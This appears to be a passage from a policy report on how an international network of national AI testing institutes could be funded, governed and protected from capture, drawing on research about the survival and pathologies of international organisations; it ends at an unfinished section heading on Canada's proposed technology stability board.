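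The example uses rounded estimates of 2025 GDP, in trillions of dollars: 30.6 for the United States, 21.1 for the European Union, 4.3 for Japan, 4.0 for the United Kingdom, 3.4 for France, 2.3 for Canada, 1.9 for Korea, 1.8 for Australia, 0.57 for Singapore and 0.14 for Kenya. It uses institute budgets of $80 million for the United Kingdom and $10 million for each of the others except Kenya. It sets Kenya's budget at zero because in 2024 Kenya had not said whether it would create an institute.

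| Member | Equal shares | By GDP, France counted twice | By GDP, France counted once | By institute budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $300,000 | $1,310,000 | $1,380,000 | $188,000 |
| United Kingdom | $300,000 | $171,000 | $180,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Singapore | $300,000 | $24,000 | $26,000 | $188,000 |
| Kenya | $300,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | Nothing |
| European Union | $300,000 | $903,000 | $796,000 | $188,000 |
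| France | $300,000 | $145,000 | $153,000 | $188,000 |

Equal shares would be simple, but Kenya would pay about 50 times what it would owe under a GDP formula. A GDP formula would cost the United States at least $1.3 million, or 13 per cent of its centre's budget, so the money would probably have to come from another part of the government. Britain's share would be about 0.2 per cent of its institute's budget. If shares were based on institute budgets instead, Britain would pay more than the United States, and half the total, because it had chosen to spend more on testing AI. That would discourage members from building stronger institutes, which the network wants them to do.

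The budget column is also the least reliable. If the members counted the EU AI Office's initial funding as an annual budget of about $50 million, the EU's bill would rise to $750,000 and Britain's would fall to $1.2 million.

France complicates the GDP columns because it has its own seat and its economy is also part of the EU's. If both were counted in full, they would together pay about $1.05 million, roughly $100,000 more than the EU's whole economy would justify. Subtracting France's GDP from the EU's corrects the formula, but French taxpayers would still help to pay the EU's share through their contributions to the EU budget. Equal shares have the same overlap, because France would pay both through the EU and in its own name, while Germany would pay only through the EU. The FATF has both France and the European Commission as members, so governments can evidently accept this kind of overlap.

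A cap on each member's share would change the bills more than any correction for France. The UN limits any one country to 22 per cent of its regular budget. Under the same limit, the United States and the EU would each pay $660,000, whether or not the EU's figure included France. Britain would pay about $365,000, Singapore $52,000 and Kenya $13,000. The middle-sized members would bear most of the extra cost, but the office would depend less on one government.

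### Should votes follow money?

Allen and Adamson of CSIS wanted members that contribute more to have a greater say in the long run. They saw weaknesses in the alternatives, because deciding by consensus can make it hard to act and a rotating leader may put its own interests first. They also hoped that rewarding contributions would encourage governments to invest more.

They did not turn this into a voting formula. The simplest one to try gives each member votes in proportion to its institute's budget, using the assumptions from the example above.

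| Voting rule | United States | United Kingdom | Singapore | Kenya |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vote each | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| By institute budget | 6% | 50% | 6% | 0% |
| By institute budget, if the US centre had $100 million | 40% | 32% | 4% | 0% |
| By GDP, France counted once | 46% | 6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Half the votes shared equally, half by institute budget | 8% | 30% | 8% | 5% |
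| Consensus | Can block | Can block | Can block | Can block |

If votes were proportional to budgets, the other nine members together could not outvote Britain, and Britain would need only one ally with an institute to pass anything by simple majority. Kenya would have no vote. A mixed rule, with half the votes shared equally and half allocated by budget, would be less extreme. Britain would hold 30 per cent of the votes, so it could not block a proposal alone if decisions needed two-thirds.

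At the International Monetary Fund, members' votes depend mostly on their financial quotas, plus a small equal allocation for each country. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them alone. The Fund's members agreed in 2010 to give emerging economies larger quotas, but the change took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress had approved it. Weighted voting can therefore let the largest member's legislature delay a decision for the whole organisation.

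An institute's budget is a rough measure of what it does for the Network. Much of the British budget pays for tests on behalf of the British government. NIST supplied a draft for the July 2026 guide, and Singapore ran the main tests in one strand of the third joint exercise, but vote shares based on budgets would reflect neither contribution. CSIS wanted time and expertise to count as well. Somebody would then have to decide what a week of a Singaporean engineer's time was worth compared with a cash payment from Canada, and members would have a stake in the answer.

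### A small budget and the largest companies

CSIS argued that the United States should lead because the companies were based there and the American institute had the capacity to contribute. Allen and Adamson added that Washington should commit enough time and resources to deserve the position. Because Congress was considering a large budget increase, it was reasonable to expect that both reasons would favour the United States.

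The United States still hosts most of the leading AI developers, but if votes were allocated by budget, its centre would get 6 per cent of them, the same as Singapore. The United States may also have less expertise to contribute. According to ABC News, the centre has lost staff, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

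The United States would be unlikely to accept votes weighted by budget, because it would have so few votes over testing practices for its own companies. But it could exert influence without them. In September 2026 it interrupted British access to new American models without consulting the Network. Weighting votes by budget would therefore do little to limit American power, and it would shift formal power from the smaller members to Britain.

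Congress could change the vote shares quickly. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026 would give the centre $20 million a year. FedScoop reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount as an amendment, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the centre would need. Kratsios, the White House adviser, agreed that it could use more money. With $100 million, the United States would have the largest share of the votes, and the smaller members' shares would fall even though they had not cut their own budgets.

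More American spending on testing would be welcome, and the incentive CSIS described might encourage it. But equal votes, with payments that rise with GDP up to a cap, would suit ten members better. Institutes that do more would still gain influence by leading projects and writing the drafts that others edit.

### When a large payer stops paying

Under a voluntary system, a government that stops paying breaks no rule and owes nothing. The secretariat then has to find the money elsewhere or cut staff. Funders can also choose what to support. In an office of three people, a funder who tied a grant to one project could decide what a third of the staff worked on.

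An assessed contribution creates a debt, but it does not guarantee that the money will arrive. The United States paid 22 per cent of the regular budget of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, until 2011. It stopped when UNESCO admitted Palestine as a full member, because American law barred payments to UN agencies that did so. UNESCO had to cut its spending, and the United States lost its vote in 2013 and left at the end of 2018. When it rejoined in 2023, it agreed to pay off more than $600 million in arrears over several years.

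Governments can also withhold required payments as a bargaining tactic. Japan held back its UNESCO dues for much of 2016, after the agency's Memory of the World register accepted Chinese documents on the Nanjing massacre. It eventually paid, and in 2021 UNESCO's members changed the register's rules, as Japan had wanted, to let governments object to nominations. Japan had one vote like every other member, but it was one of the largest contributors, and the threat of withholding its dues probably helped its case.

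The Network would be more exposed than UNESCO was to a member ending its payments. If the United States stopped paying under an uncapped GDP formula, the other nine members would have to pay about 85 per cent more to keep a $3 million office open. The increase would be 28 per cent with a 22 per cent cap and 11 per cent with equal shares. If Britain withdrew from a system based on institute budgets, the other members would have to double their payments.

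Suspending the vote of a member that owes dues would be a stronger sanction in a group that decides by consensus, because that member would lose its power to block decisions. The member might also leave. Members could prepare for this by collecting payments a year in advance and keeping a reserve of perhaps six months' spending. Longer funding commitments would help only where governments can make them credibly. Britain has planned its institute's budget to 2029/30, whereas CFG noted that the American institute's funding depended on Congress each year. Assessed American dues would also need annual approval.

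A smaller office would be much easier to keep running if the United States stopped paying. Three staff would cost roughly $730,000 a year at the FATF's average cost per staff member, and the United States would owe about $335,000 of that under the GDP formula. The other nine members could replace that money for an average of $37,000 each.

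## Do secretariats and charters help international bodies survive?

Political scientists have studied why some international organisations last and others disappear, mostly by comparing those that governments founded by treaty and gave their own office. Their clearest finding is that organisations with more than 50 staff rarely disappear. The secretariats proposed for the Network would be much smaller. Organisations can also last for decades while doing very little.

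### How organisations end

*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) cites political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815, of which 218, or 39 per cent, no longer exist. Governments formally dissolved 58, replaced 61 with new organisations and merged 40 into others. Another 48 gradually became inactive, in some cases because members stopped sending money or delegates. The Network could most easily end this way, because it has no office and no rules for dissolving itself.

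New organisations are more likely to end than old ones, but most survive their early years. Forty-seven of the 561 ended within ten years of their founding, or about one in 12. In the same data, technical and scientific organisations were less likely to end than economic ones, and another body often took over the work of those that did. Organisations with many members and open admission also lasted longer, but their size may partly result from their success, since successful organisations attract members.

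In *What Kills International Organizations?*, a later study that adds case histories, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that outside shocks were a leading reason international organizations ended. For example, a secretariat founded in 1902 to standardise drug names had nine member countries when the First World War cut off travel and funds, and its work soon stopped. The World Health Organization took up the task after 1948.

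### Fifty staff

Debre and Dijkstra examined 150 organisations from a standard list of 534, chosen to represent different regions and subjects. By 2014, 36 had died, 16 had given way to a successor, nine had become part of another organisation and 89 were alive. An organisation counted as dead if no other body took over its work and it fell below three member states, held no plenary meeting for more than ten years or lost its secretariat.

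They used a Cox model, which estimates how much a trait raises or lowers the risk that an organisation still alive at a given age will die at that age. The model allowed for wars between members, falling national income, the level of democracy and differences in members' UN votes. None of these clearly affected the risk of death, but having more than 50 staff did. The coefficient for staff size in the full model for 1945 to 2014 is −2.22. Cox coefficients are logarithms, so organisations with more than 50 staff faced about 11 per cent of the risk that smaller ones did. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.86 and a 95 per cent range from about 2 to 59 per cent.

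Only four organisations with large secretariats ceased to exist. Three of them, including the League of Nations, ended because of upheavals on the scale of the Second World War or the end of the Cold War. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, was closest to the Network in subject. According to Debre and Dijkstra, it closed despite its large staff because its field was changing quickly and UNESCO was competing with it. The Network faces similar conditions.

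Gaps in the staff data could exaggerate the result. Exact numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of those without them had failed. Debre and Dijkstra classed an organisation as small if the sources gave no sign of a sizeable staff. An obscure body that collapsed decades ago probably left few records, so some failed organisations may be wrongly classed as small. But they also checked older yearbooks and found that most organisations stayed in the same size group for as long as they existed.

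### What the rules add

Debre and Dijkstra also checked founding treaties for flexible features that they expected to help an organisation adapt, namely withdrawal and amendment clauses, a loosely worded mandate and majority voting. Only majority voting was clearly linked to survival. Organisations that allowed it had a higher risk of death in roughly their first ten years and a lower risk later. Of the 60 that allowed it, 12 had died, after 15 years on average.

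The result for the other clauses is hard to interpret because most treaties contain them. Only about a quarter of the organisations lacked rules on amendment or withdrawal. More importantly, all the organisations had a founding agreement, so the study can't show whether adopting a charter would help a body that has none.

Organisations with more elaborate institutions, such as procedures for settling disputes or enforcing decisions, were not clearly less likely to die, but their risk of being replaced by a new organisation was about a fifth of that for simpler bodies. That estimate rests on 16 replacements. The charter provisions discussed for the Network cover admission, confidentiality and the chair, so the Network would still be one of the simpler bodies if it adopted them.

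### Why staff might matter

Researchers give several reasons why a secretariat could keep an organisation going, and a small office could provide only some of them.

Two or three staff could preserve knowledge of past agreements and give outsiders a fixed address. But the organisations with small secretariats in Debre and Dijkstra's sample also had records and an address, and they died most often. These are evidently not enough to save an organisation in trouble. A small staff may still be better than none, but the study could not test this because nearly every organisation in it had some staff.

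Staff can also help members reach compromises, find new tasks and look for money. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency campaigned for other governments to pay more and kept operating. The staff of a three-person office would have the same personal interest in keeping their jobs, but less power to protect them and little time for such a campaign.

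Elaborate organisations are also harder to leave or close. Debre and Dijkstra contrast Britain's departure from the European Union with Burundi's far simpler departure from the International Criminal Court. A small office would barely make the Network harder to leave, although a charter with a notice period would make it slightly harder.

### Does support come first?

Governments tend to give more staff to organisations they value and to keep those organisations alive. Large secretariats could therefore be correlated with survival even if the staff made no difference. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this problem, known as endogeneity, and claim only to have established a relationship between secretariat size and survival.

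The studies' statistical controls don't separate the effect of staff from the effect of members' support, because two governments may vote alike at the UN and still care very differently about a particular fisheries commission or standards body. To separate the two effects, researchers would need cases in which staffing changed for reasons unrelated to the members' commitment.

The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, partly to honour the Guyanese prime minister who had helped to found the organisation. Guyana was relatively prosperous then. Gray (2018) reports in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* that the secretariat struggled to recruit senior staff as the country grew poorer and the city more violent. CARICOM survived, but it has often failed to carry out what its leaders agree. One case proves little, but weaker staffing here seems to have reduced the organisation's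 usefulness more than its chance of survival.

UNRWA's campaign also suggests that staff can have some independent effect, since they acted after support for the agency had fallen. But the agency still needed other governments willing to pay. If the United States lost interest in the Network, its staff would be asking for help from nine governments that already pay for their own institutes.

### Alive but doing little

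Gray studied how active 70 international economic organisations were between 1948 and 2013. An organisation counted as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard economic model predicted from their size, distance and shared history. Gray called it a "zombie" if it still operated but trade fell short of that prediction. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

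Gray then tested whether organisations with better staff and more independence were more likely to be alive. Gray had no direct measure of staff quality, so used the extra pay that the US State Department gives employees for working in difficult cities as a proxy. Organisations based in such cities were less likely to be alive, and those whose staff had more independence in practice, on a scale from 0 to 5, were more likely to be alive. A score of 2 means the staff collect information and give advice, while 4 means they can veto proposals. The office that Adan and colleagues proposed for the Network would probably score no more than 2.

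The hardship measure is indirect, and it may partly reflect the problems of a whole region. Gray controlled for members' income and, in further tests, for region, and the main results held. Gray responds to the endogeneity concern by arguing that governments would be unlikely to rent a building and hire people for an organisation they expected to fail. That answers the idea that governments design bodies to fail, but governments may still found them with good intentions and very different levels of commitment.

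Gray also notes that organisations can thrive without a bureaucracy if their members only need to coordinate. Much of the Network's published work requires only coordination, since each institute benefits when others report their tests in the same way and none gains much by departing from a common method. Sharing secret findings or admitting China is harder because members' interests conflict.

A "zombie" organisation, one that continues but produces little, may still have some value. Gray (2026) gives the OECD's predecessor as an example in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, a policy brief for the United Nations University. The United States created the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. When the aid ran out in the 1950s, the organisation produced less, but governments kept meeting there and turned it into the OECD in 1961. Debre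 and Dijkstra count this change as a replacement, which they treat as a kind of failure, so whether an organisation "survived" can depend on how a researcher classifies a new name and treaty.

A small office could keep the Network available in the same way through a few years of political disagreement, at little cost. The contacts, procedures and confidentiality agreements it kept would last longer than a guide to testing AI agents, which might be out of date within a year or two.

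### Organisation without a secretariat

Governments often prefer not to create a secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argue that governments choose informal bodies when they want more flexibility or speed, or prefer ambiguity and weaker enforcement. These bodies meet regularly but have no treaty or permanent secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, give the G20 as an example and explain that such bodies let governments organise without giving up their autonomy.

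*The new terrain of global governance* counts organisations founded with non-binding instruments as informal, and puts them at a third of the international organisations now operating. Debre and Dijkstra quote Vabulas and Snidal's finding that informal bodies are "remarkably durable", and say that it calls for more thought about the effects of flexibility.

The durability of informal bodies weakens the case that the Network needs a secretariat to survive, but their survival may not mean much. An informal body costs almost nothing to keep, so governments have little reason to abolish it. It can also be inactive for years without outsiders noticing, since it has no staff to dismiss or lease to end.

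Vabulas and Snidal describe informal organisations that bring together high-level representatives of states. The Network isn't quite that kind of body, because heads of agencies run it. The medical device forum and the International Competition Network are closer comparisons, and both have lasted through many changes of government without a treaty. But both are successful examples, so a fair test would also have to include agency networks that stopped meeting.

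### Ten members, two years on

The table applies the research to the Network as it is now, and to a Network with a charter and an office of three.

| Trait | Link with survival | The Network now | With a charter and three staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 50 staff | Much lower risk of death | No staff of its own | Still small |
| Dispute settlement or enforcement | Lower risk of replacement | None | Probably none |
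| Majority voting | Riskier for about ten years, safer later | No voting rule | Depends on the charter |
| Technical task | Lower risk of death | Yes | Yes |
| Large, open membership | Lower risk of death | Ten members, no admission rule | Could grow if the charter opened admission |
| Similar foreign policies | Lower risk of replacement | Mostly allies, but divided over AI | Unchanged |

A staff of 51, enough to put the network in the 50-staff group, would cost about $12 million a year at the FATF's average cost per head. That is more than the American centre's whole budget. Even if members paid for it, the network might not last longer, because a large staff may only be a sign of members' commitment.

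The shift in American and British policy is the more immediate danger. Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations whose members voted more differently at the UN were more likely to be replaced, though not more likely to die. UN votes are a poor guide to disagreements over AI, but the result suggests that members who cannot agree may set up a new body instead. A three-person office would have little power to stop them.

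A member might also leave the Network. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied withdrawals between 1815 and 2014 in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, later published as an article (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024)). They found that an organisation often lasted just as long after one member left, but was more likely to die after several did. When a region's dominant power left, the remaining members sometimes made reforms that strengthened the organisation. The Network's members can't count on the same outcome if the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, leaves.

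Gray's policy brief recommends judging an organisation by its meetings and output, and comparing both with its own past. By that standard, the Network is active for now. Its members have kept meeting, and in 2026 they published the areas of consensus and the best-practice guide. But two years is a short baseline, and if the Network's purpose is to learn how to evaluate AI, its joint tests matter more than its documents.

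Gray also advises governments to ask whether an organisation produces too little because its members don't want more or because its staff can't manage more. The conflicting accounts of the third joint exercise are a problem of capacity, while the American absence from it looks more like a lack of demand. In Gray's view, redesigning an organisation cannot substitute for political authorisation. Two Caribbean examples in the brief support this. The West Indian Federation, a political union with far more formal structure than the Network would have, collapsed in 1962, four years after its founding, after Jamaica and then Trinidad and Tobago left. The Association of Caribbean States gave up its larger ambitions for narrower work on subjects such as transport and disaster management, and has survived since 1994 without a strong bureaucracy.

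The Network has narrowed its work too, and if it ended, some of that work could continue elsewhere. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, found that 21 of 26 major organisations that had closed passed rules or assets to other bodies. The International Refugee Organization, for example, helped shape the UN refugee agency that followed it. The Network has less to pass on, and its guides, translated tasks and records are spread among the institutes that made them. A charter could state who may reuse this material if the members stop meeting.

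## Could a formal structure slow the Network or let others steer it?

A charter could slow the Network if its rules are too hard to change while governments rewrite their AI policies every year or two. A secretariat might suffer bureaucratic capture, in which its staff, its host, its main funder or an interested industry steers it instead of the members as a whole. A charter without a secretariat could make the Network rigid but would leave outsiders little to capture, while a secretariat with hardly any rules would be flexible but easy to take over.

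### Would a charter have driven the United States out?

The members changed the Network's name and focus in December 2025 without, as far as is publicly known, amending any document. A charter signed at the launch would have made this harder if it had named safety as the Network's purpose and required consensus for amendments. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CAISI to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. Under such a charter, American officials would then have had to win an amendment, work under a purpose their government had dropped, or leave. Any one of the three members that opposed a new name in July 2025 could have blocked the amendment.

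CAISI's February 2026 announcement makes this danger plausible. In it, NIST ties American participation to Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, and promises that CAISI will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. Officials who justify membership in those terms would have struggled to defend a charter with a different aim. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported. The Network doesn't regulate anyone, but a signed safety charter would have looked more like regulation than an informal group does.

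The United States also had reasons to stay, since CAISI claimed much of the credit for the Network's work in its announcement. A government that wants other countries to adopt its testing methods loses some influence by leaving the group that agrees on them. The United States could also have stayed and done little, as it did when it skipped the third joint testing exercise. If the charter had kept the Mission Statement's "as appropriate" clauses, membership would have required almost nothing.

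A charter might instead have protected the original purpose. To change it, the American and British governments would have had to propose new wording, and the other members could have refused or asked for something in return, such as a promise to keep helping countries without institutes. Kenya probably had the most to lose from the narrower focus, and an amendment procedure would have given it a formal say.

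American policy is also still changing. Reuters, in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), interpreted the end of the restrictions on British testing as a softer stance on international safety work. Reuters also reported that a new White House task force had told developers to report security incidents. If the Network adjusts its purpose whenever its largest member changes policy, the smaller members can't plan around it.

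Neither version can be proved, because the United States never faced the choice and no member has published a record of the San Diego talks. Much would have depended on the wording. The riskiest charter would include a politically contested word in its purpose clause and let any member block the word's removal. A purpose such as "improving tests of advanced AI and the risks it poses" would probably have suited both the Biden and the Trump administrations, since American officials still work on chemical, biological and cyber risks under other headings.

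In *An Abdication of Global Governance?*, the political scientist Tana Johnson argues that the first design of an international institution matters because institutions "change slowly and rarely die". Many have closed, so "rarely die" is too strong, but slow change is a reason to keep a charter short, since a mistake in the text could outlast the officials who made it.

A charter would slow the Network's technical work only if it added approvals. The members published their first guide five months after their list of consensus areas, and they had not published a procedure for approving it. If ten ministries had to approve every guide, a document on testing agents could be out of date before it appeared. The members could avoid this delay by letting the heads of the institutes approve technical documents themselves.

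### Connected institutes without a centre

In July 2026 the Atlantic Council published an article arguing for connecting national institutes without a central authority, much as independent operators run the internet by following shared technical standards. Institutes would agree on common categories for reporting AI incidents, exchange tests and methods, and keep an up-to-date map of what each country can do. The article favours better coordination among existing organisations over creating new ones.

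It also gives a reason for spreading the work out. A handful of countries build and evaluate most of the influential models, so tests often miss other languages and local conditions. Regional networks, such as one built on the Smart Africa AI Council, could develop their own expertise and contribute it to shared methods. A strong central office in London or Washington might reinforce the imbalance.

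However, the comparison with the internet also supports having a small secretariat. The internet has no government, but ICANN, a Californian non-profit with several hundred employees, coordinates domain names and numerical addresses so that they stay unique. Shared incident categories would likewise need someone to maintain the current version, and the article proposes mapping national capabilities continuously instead of in a single report. Its objection to centralised control therefore applies much less to an office that maintains the institutes' shared files than to one that directs the institutes.

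### Capture by staff

The best-known academic account of how international staff go wrong is Barnett and Finnemore's *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999). They argue that an organisation's staff have power, even when it has little money, because people respect impersonal rules and expert knowledge. Staff use this power to define problems in ways that shape what governments do. The same rules and expertise can also lead staff to defeat the organisation's stated goals. Barnett and Finnemore call this a pathology when its cause lies in the organisation's culture, and they describe five ways it can happen.

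| What goes wrong | Barnett and Finnemore's example | What it might look like in a Network office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procedures become the goal | UN officials held elections in divided countries even when they thought it was too early | Staff count guides published and lose sight of whether tests improve |
| Staff apply one method everywhere | The IMF prescribed much the same austerity in Asia as it had in Latin America | Staff treat an English-language test as valid in every country |
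| Exceptions become normal | The UN refugee agency gradually relaxed its conditions for sending refugees home | Staff share a confidential result in an emergency, then do so routinely |
| Staff stop hearing outside criticism | World Bank economists misdescribed Lesotho | Evaluators recognise only the risks that they know how to measure |
| Departments pull in different directions | The refugee agency's lawyers and regional bureaus disagreed about risky returns | Unlikely in an office of three |

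The Lesotho case comes from James Ferguson's study of the World Bank. Ferguson found that the Bank's description of the country bore little resemblance to what historians, geographers and demographers knew about it. The Bank had described a country with the problems it knew how to solve, and its projects in Lesotho repeatedly failed.

Barnett and Finnemore use cases like this to illustrate their argument, so the cases can't show how often the problem occurs. They say bureaucracy makes such behaviour more likely but not certain. They also allow that governments may be to blame. An organisation may choose a bad policy because its members have ruled out the good ones, and in that case a weaker secretariat would make matters worse.

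They expect more trouble where the mission is vague, feedback is weak and the staff share one professional training. The Network's present mission, measuring what AI systems can do, is fairly precise. But feedback would be weak, because it is hard to tell whether a guide has improved anyone's evaluations. A staff of only AI evaluators would also share blind spots. Including one person with experience in a different field, such as drug regulation or accident investigation, would help.

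Staff can also influence organisations other than their own. Johnson's *The Making of Global Governance* examined a random sample of 180 intergovernmental organisations and found that officials from existing bodies had helped create about 65 per cent of them. She argues that these officials use the design stage to protect new bodies from governments. In *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, a summary of her findings published by Duck of Minerva, she reports that organisations created with officials' help are less likely to give governments vetoes and other formal means of control.

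Her main case is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Officials at the UN Environment Programme wanted a new climate institution in 1985, but the United States, the Soviet Union and many other governments opposed it. By 1987 the Reagan administration was itself drafting the plan for one. But the Panel got part of its money from the UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization, so the United States could not easily discipline it by withholding funds. In 2002 the Bush administration refused to nominate the Panel's American chair for a second term and campaigned for an Indian economist, who won and promptly criticised American environmental policy.

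*Are states losing control to IOs?* (Busby, 2015), a review of Johnson's book, praised the study as sophisticated. One difficulty with the study is that governments may invite international staff to help design the bodies they already intend to leave alone. Johnson uses statistical methods to allow for this, but no method can remove the doubt entirely. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (Johnson and Urpelainen, 2014) found that officials gain freedom in designing new bodies even when they openly oppose what governments want.

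The IPCC case also shows why members may disagree about what counts as capture. The Bush administration had reason to see the IPCC as an organisation that had escaped its founder's control, while a government worried about climate change could see it as a scientific body that had resisted political pressure. Similarly, Kenya or Singapore might welcome a Network office that could ignore Washington, and the United States might leave because of it.

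Theories about staff may also focus on the wrong source of influence. Seabrooke and Sending argue that international organisations no longer resemble traditional bureaucracies and should be understood as open systems with porous boundaries. The Network fits that description well because it already relies on people who work for national institutes, some of whom come from AI companies or later join them. Outsiders could influence its guides through these connections even if the Network never hired anyone.

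### Capture by the host

CAISI has promised to advocate for American interests, which is normal for a member of the Network but would be unacceptable if it hosted the secretariat. The same problem would arise if the British institute were the host, even though it has not described its role so bluntly.

An international host could also weaken individual members' control over the Network. According to Johnson, OECD staff took part, at governments' invitation, in the negotiations that created the International Energy Agency. OECD decisions require unanimity, but the new agency decides by majority vote, so a single government has less control over it. If OECD officials drafted the terms for housing the Network, they might similarly prefer an office less accountable to each member.

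The FATF also has its office at the OECD, but the small group of wealthy governments that founded it, led by the United States, kept tight control. They designed it with essentially no involvement from officials of Interpol, the IMF or other existing organisations. They could do this because they agreed with one another and the US Treasury had already worked out the technical practices. Johnson thinks governments also keep international staff at a distance when an issue touches their security. The Network's members have technical expertise and NIST's drafts, and some of their work concerns national security, but they agree less than the FATF's founders did. They could protect themselves by writing the hosting terms before asking the OECD for a price.

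### Capture by the main payer

A cap on national contributions would protect the Network's office much as mixed funding protected the IPCC.

The United States can apply stronger pressure than money, as the interruption of British testing in September 2026 showed. ITPro reported that a senior American official, speaking to Politico, defended the White House's request by pointing out that the developers were "American companies". No rule about dues could have prevented the interruption. Britain recovered its access through lobbying and personal contacts. NDTV Profit reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited a summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

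The episode supports the case for flexibility, since two governments settled the matter in a few weeks without a formal dispute. But few other members could have arranged such a meeting. A charter could at least require a member to tell the others when it restricts a coordinator's access to models, so they could decide whether the coordinator should continue to lead work on those systems.

### Capture by industry

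The papers written before the San Francisco meeting treated industry influence as a present concern. Adan and colleagues noted that critics already considered some national institutes too close to AI companies, and they distinguished real capture from the appearance of it. Neither their paper nor *Safer together* described a case of a company changing an institute's findings.

The consortium that NIST created alongside its AI safety institute, to advise on measurement, shows a possible route for influence. Its members have included Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk, as well as state and local governments and non-profits. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium grew from about 200 members to about 280, but that NIST has not published records of its meetings, goals or achievements. In May 2026 NIST invited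 more organisations to join and said it would choose them on a first-come, first-served basis.

NIST also wrote the draft that much of the Network's July 2026 guide relies on. CAISI says it develops its contributions to the Network "in close concert with industry", so companies had opportunities to shape the American draft before the other nine members saw it. This doesn't show that they weakened it. NIST published the draft for comment, so critics could respond, and developers know a great deal about testing their own systems. But outsiders can't compare what companies asked for in private with what NIST wrote.

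The Network's gatherings are also hard to follow. The UK AI Security Institute reports that "industry leaders" and civil society organisations joined the members in Seoul in July 2026, but does not name them. Companies have an interest in these discussions because the guide covers how third-party evaluators should test their products. They would face less trouble if the guide accepted weak tests.

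Companies could also influence the institutes by refusing access. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute before any reported request from the White House. An institute that needs a company's cooperation for its next test might report less critically on the last one, though nobody has produced evidence that the British institute has done so. A secretariat that handles records and never tests unreleased models would have less reason to please developers, which is another argument for keeping such tests out of a secretariat's work.

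### Six safeguards and their costs

*Accountability and bureaucratic pathologies in international organizations*, a reply to Barnett and Finnemore, argues that greater accountability might change an organisation's staff culture and make at least some pathologies less likely. This doesn't show which rules would work best in a three-person office.

An expiring mandate like the FATF's early ones would deal with both objections, since members could revise the purpose at each renewal and close an office that had stopped serving them. However, good staff would start looking for other jobs in the final year, and the office could not make long commitments. If renewal required consensus, one government could block it and shut the office, so a majority of seven out of ten would be safer. A five-year term would also be better than a three-year one, because three years from the November 2024 launch would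 have ended under the same American administration that wanted the Network to change.

Members could lend staff to the office for limited terms. These staff would bring recent technical experience and have less time to build an office that serves itself. But they would expect to return to their own governments, so they might put those governments' interests ahead of the Network's. Turnover would also be high. If three people served two-year terms, one would leave every eight months on average. Barnett and Finnemore warn that new staff may not know that their predecessors once considered a routine practice dangerous. The Network could reduce this loss of knowledge by appointing one long-term records manager and requiring staff to write down the reasons for any exception to a rule.

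Capping the secretariat's staff would address Adan and colleagues' fear that it could become a separate centre of power. A cap of five would let an office of three grow a little. A low cap would make the office slower in an emergency. Staff might also get around the cap by hiring consultants, so it should include contractors and people on loan.

Publishing accounts is the cheapest safeguard. The office would need an audit and a few days of staff time each year, and some donors might withdraw if they disliked publicity. But ordinary accounts would miss much of what matters, because a company can offer computing time, early access to a model or an engineer's help without paying anyone. The Network should list these gifts too, along with the companies that attend its meetings and their written comments on draft guides. Collecting comments in writing might add several weeks to each guide.

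Conflict-of-interest rules could bar secretariat staff from holding shares in AI developers and make them wait before joining one. Few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for the companies that build them, so strict rules would make hiring slower and perhaps more expensive. A long waiting period would be especially hard to justify for someone on a two-year contract. Banning shares, requiring public declarations of interests and setting a short wait of perhaps six months would be more realistic. The rules should also cover the institute staff who write the guides, since they have more influence over the contents than a records office would.

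Outside review would give the secretariat the criticism that Barnett and Finnemore think many organisations lack. They describe the World Bank as uninterested in evaluating its own projects, and cite a complaint by the peacekeeping scholar Jarat Chopra that the UN arranged its inquiries after Somalia so that nothing damaging could emerge. The Network's reviewers would therefore need the right to publish without approval from the secretariat or the members.

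If a review took a month of each employee's time in an office of three, it would use a twelfth of the office's working year. One review shortly before each renewal would be enough, and the members could use the findings to decide whether to continue. Reviewing guides after publication would avoid delaying them, although evaluators might follow a flawed guide for some months before anyone corrected it.

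## Would Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board replace the Network or house it?

In September 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a global "technology stability board" to help oversee AI. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it would evaluate models before their release, which some of the Network's institutes already do at home. Canada does not appear to have published a text for the board, and by early December it had not confirmed that the board would exist. Carney modelled his proposal on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), whose charter and working rules are public, so the FSB is the best guide to what the new board could mean for the Network.

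### What Canada has proposed

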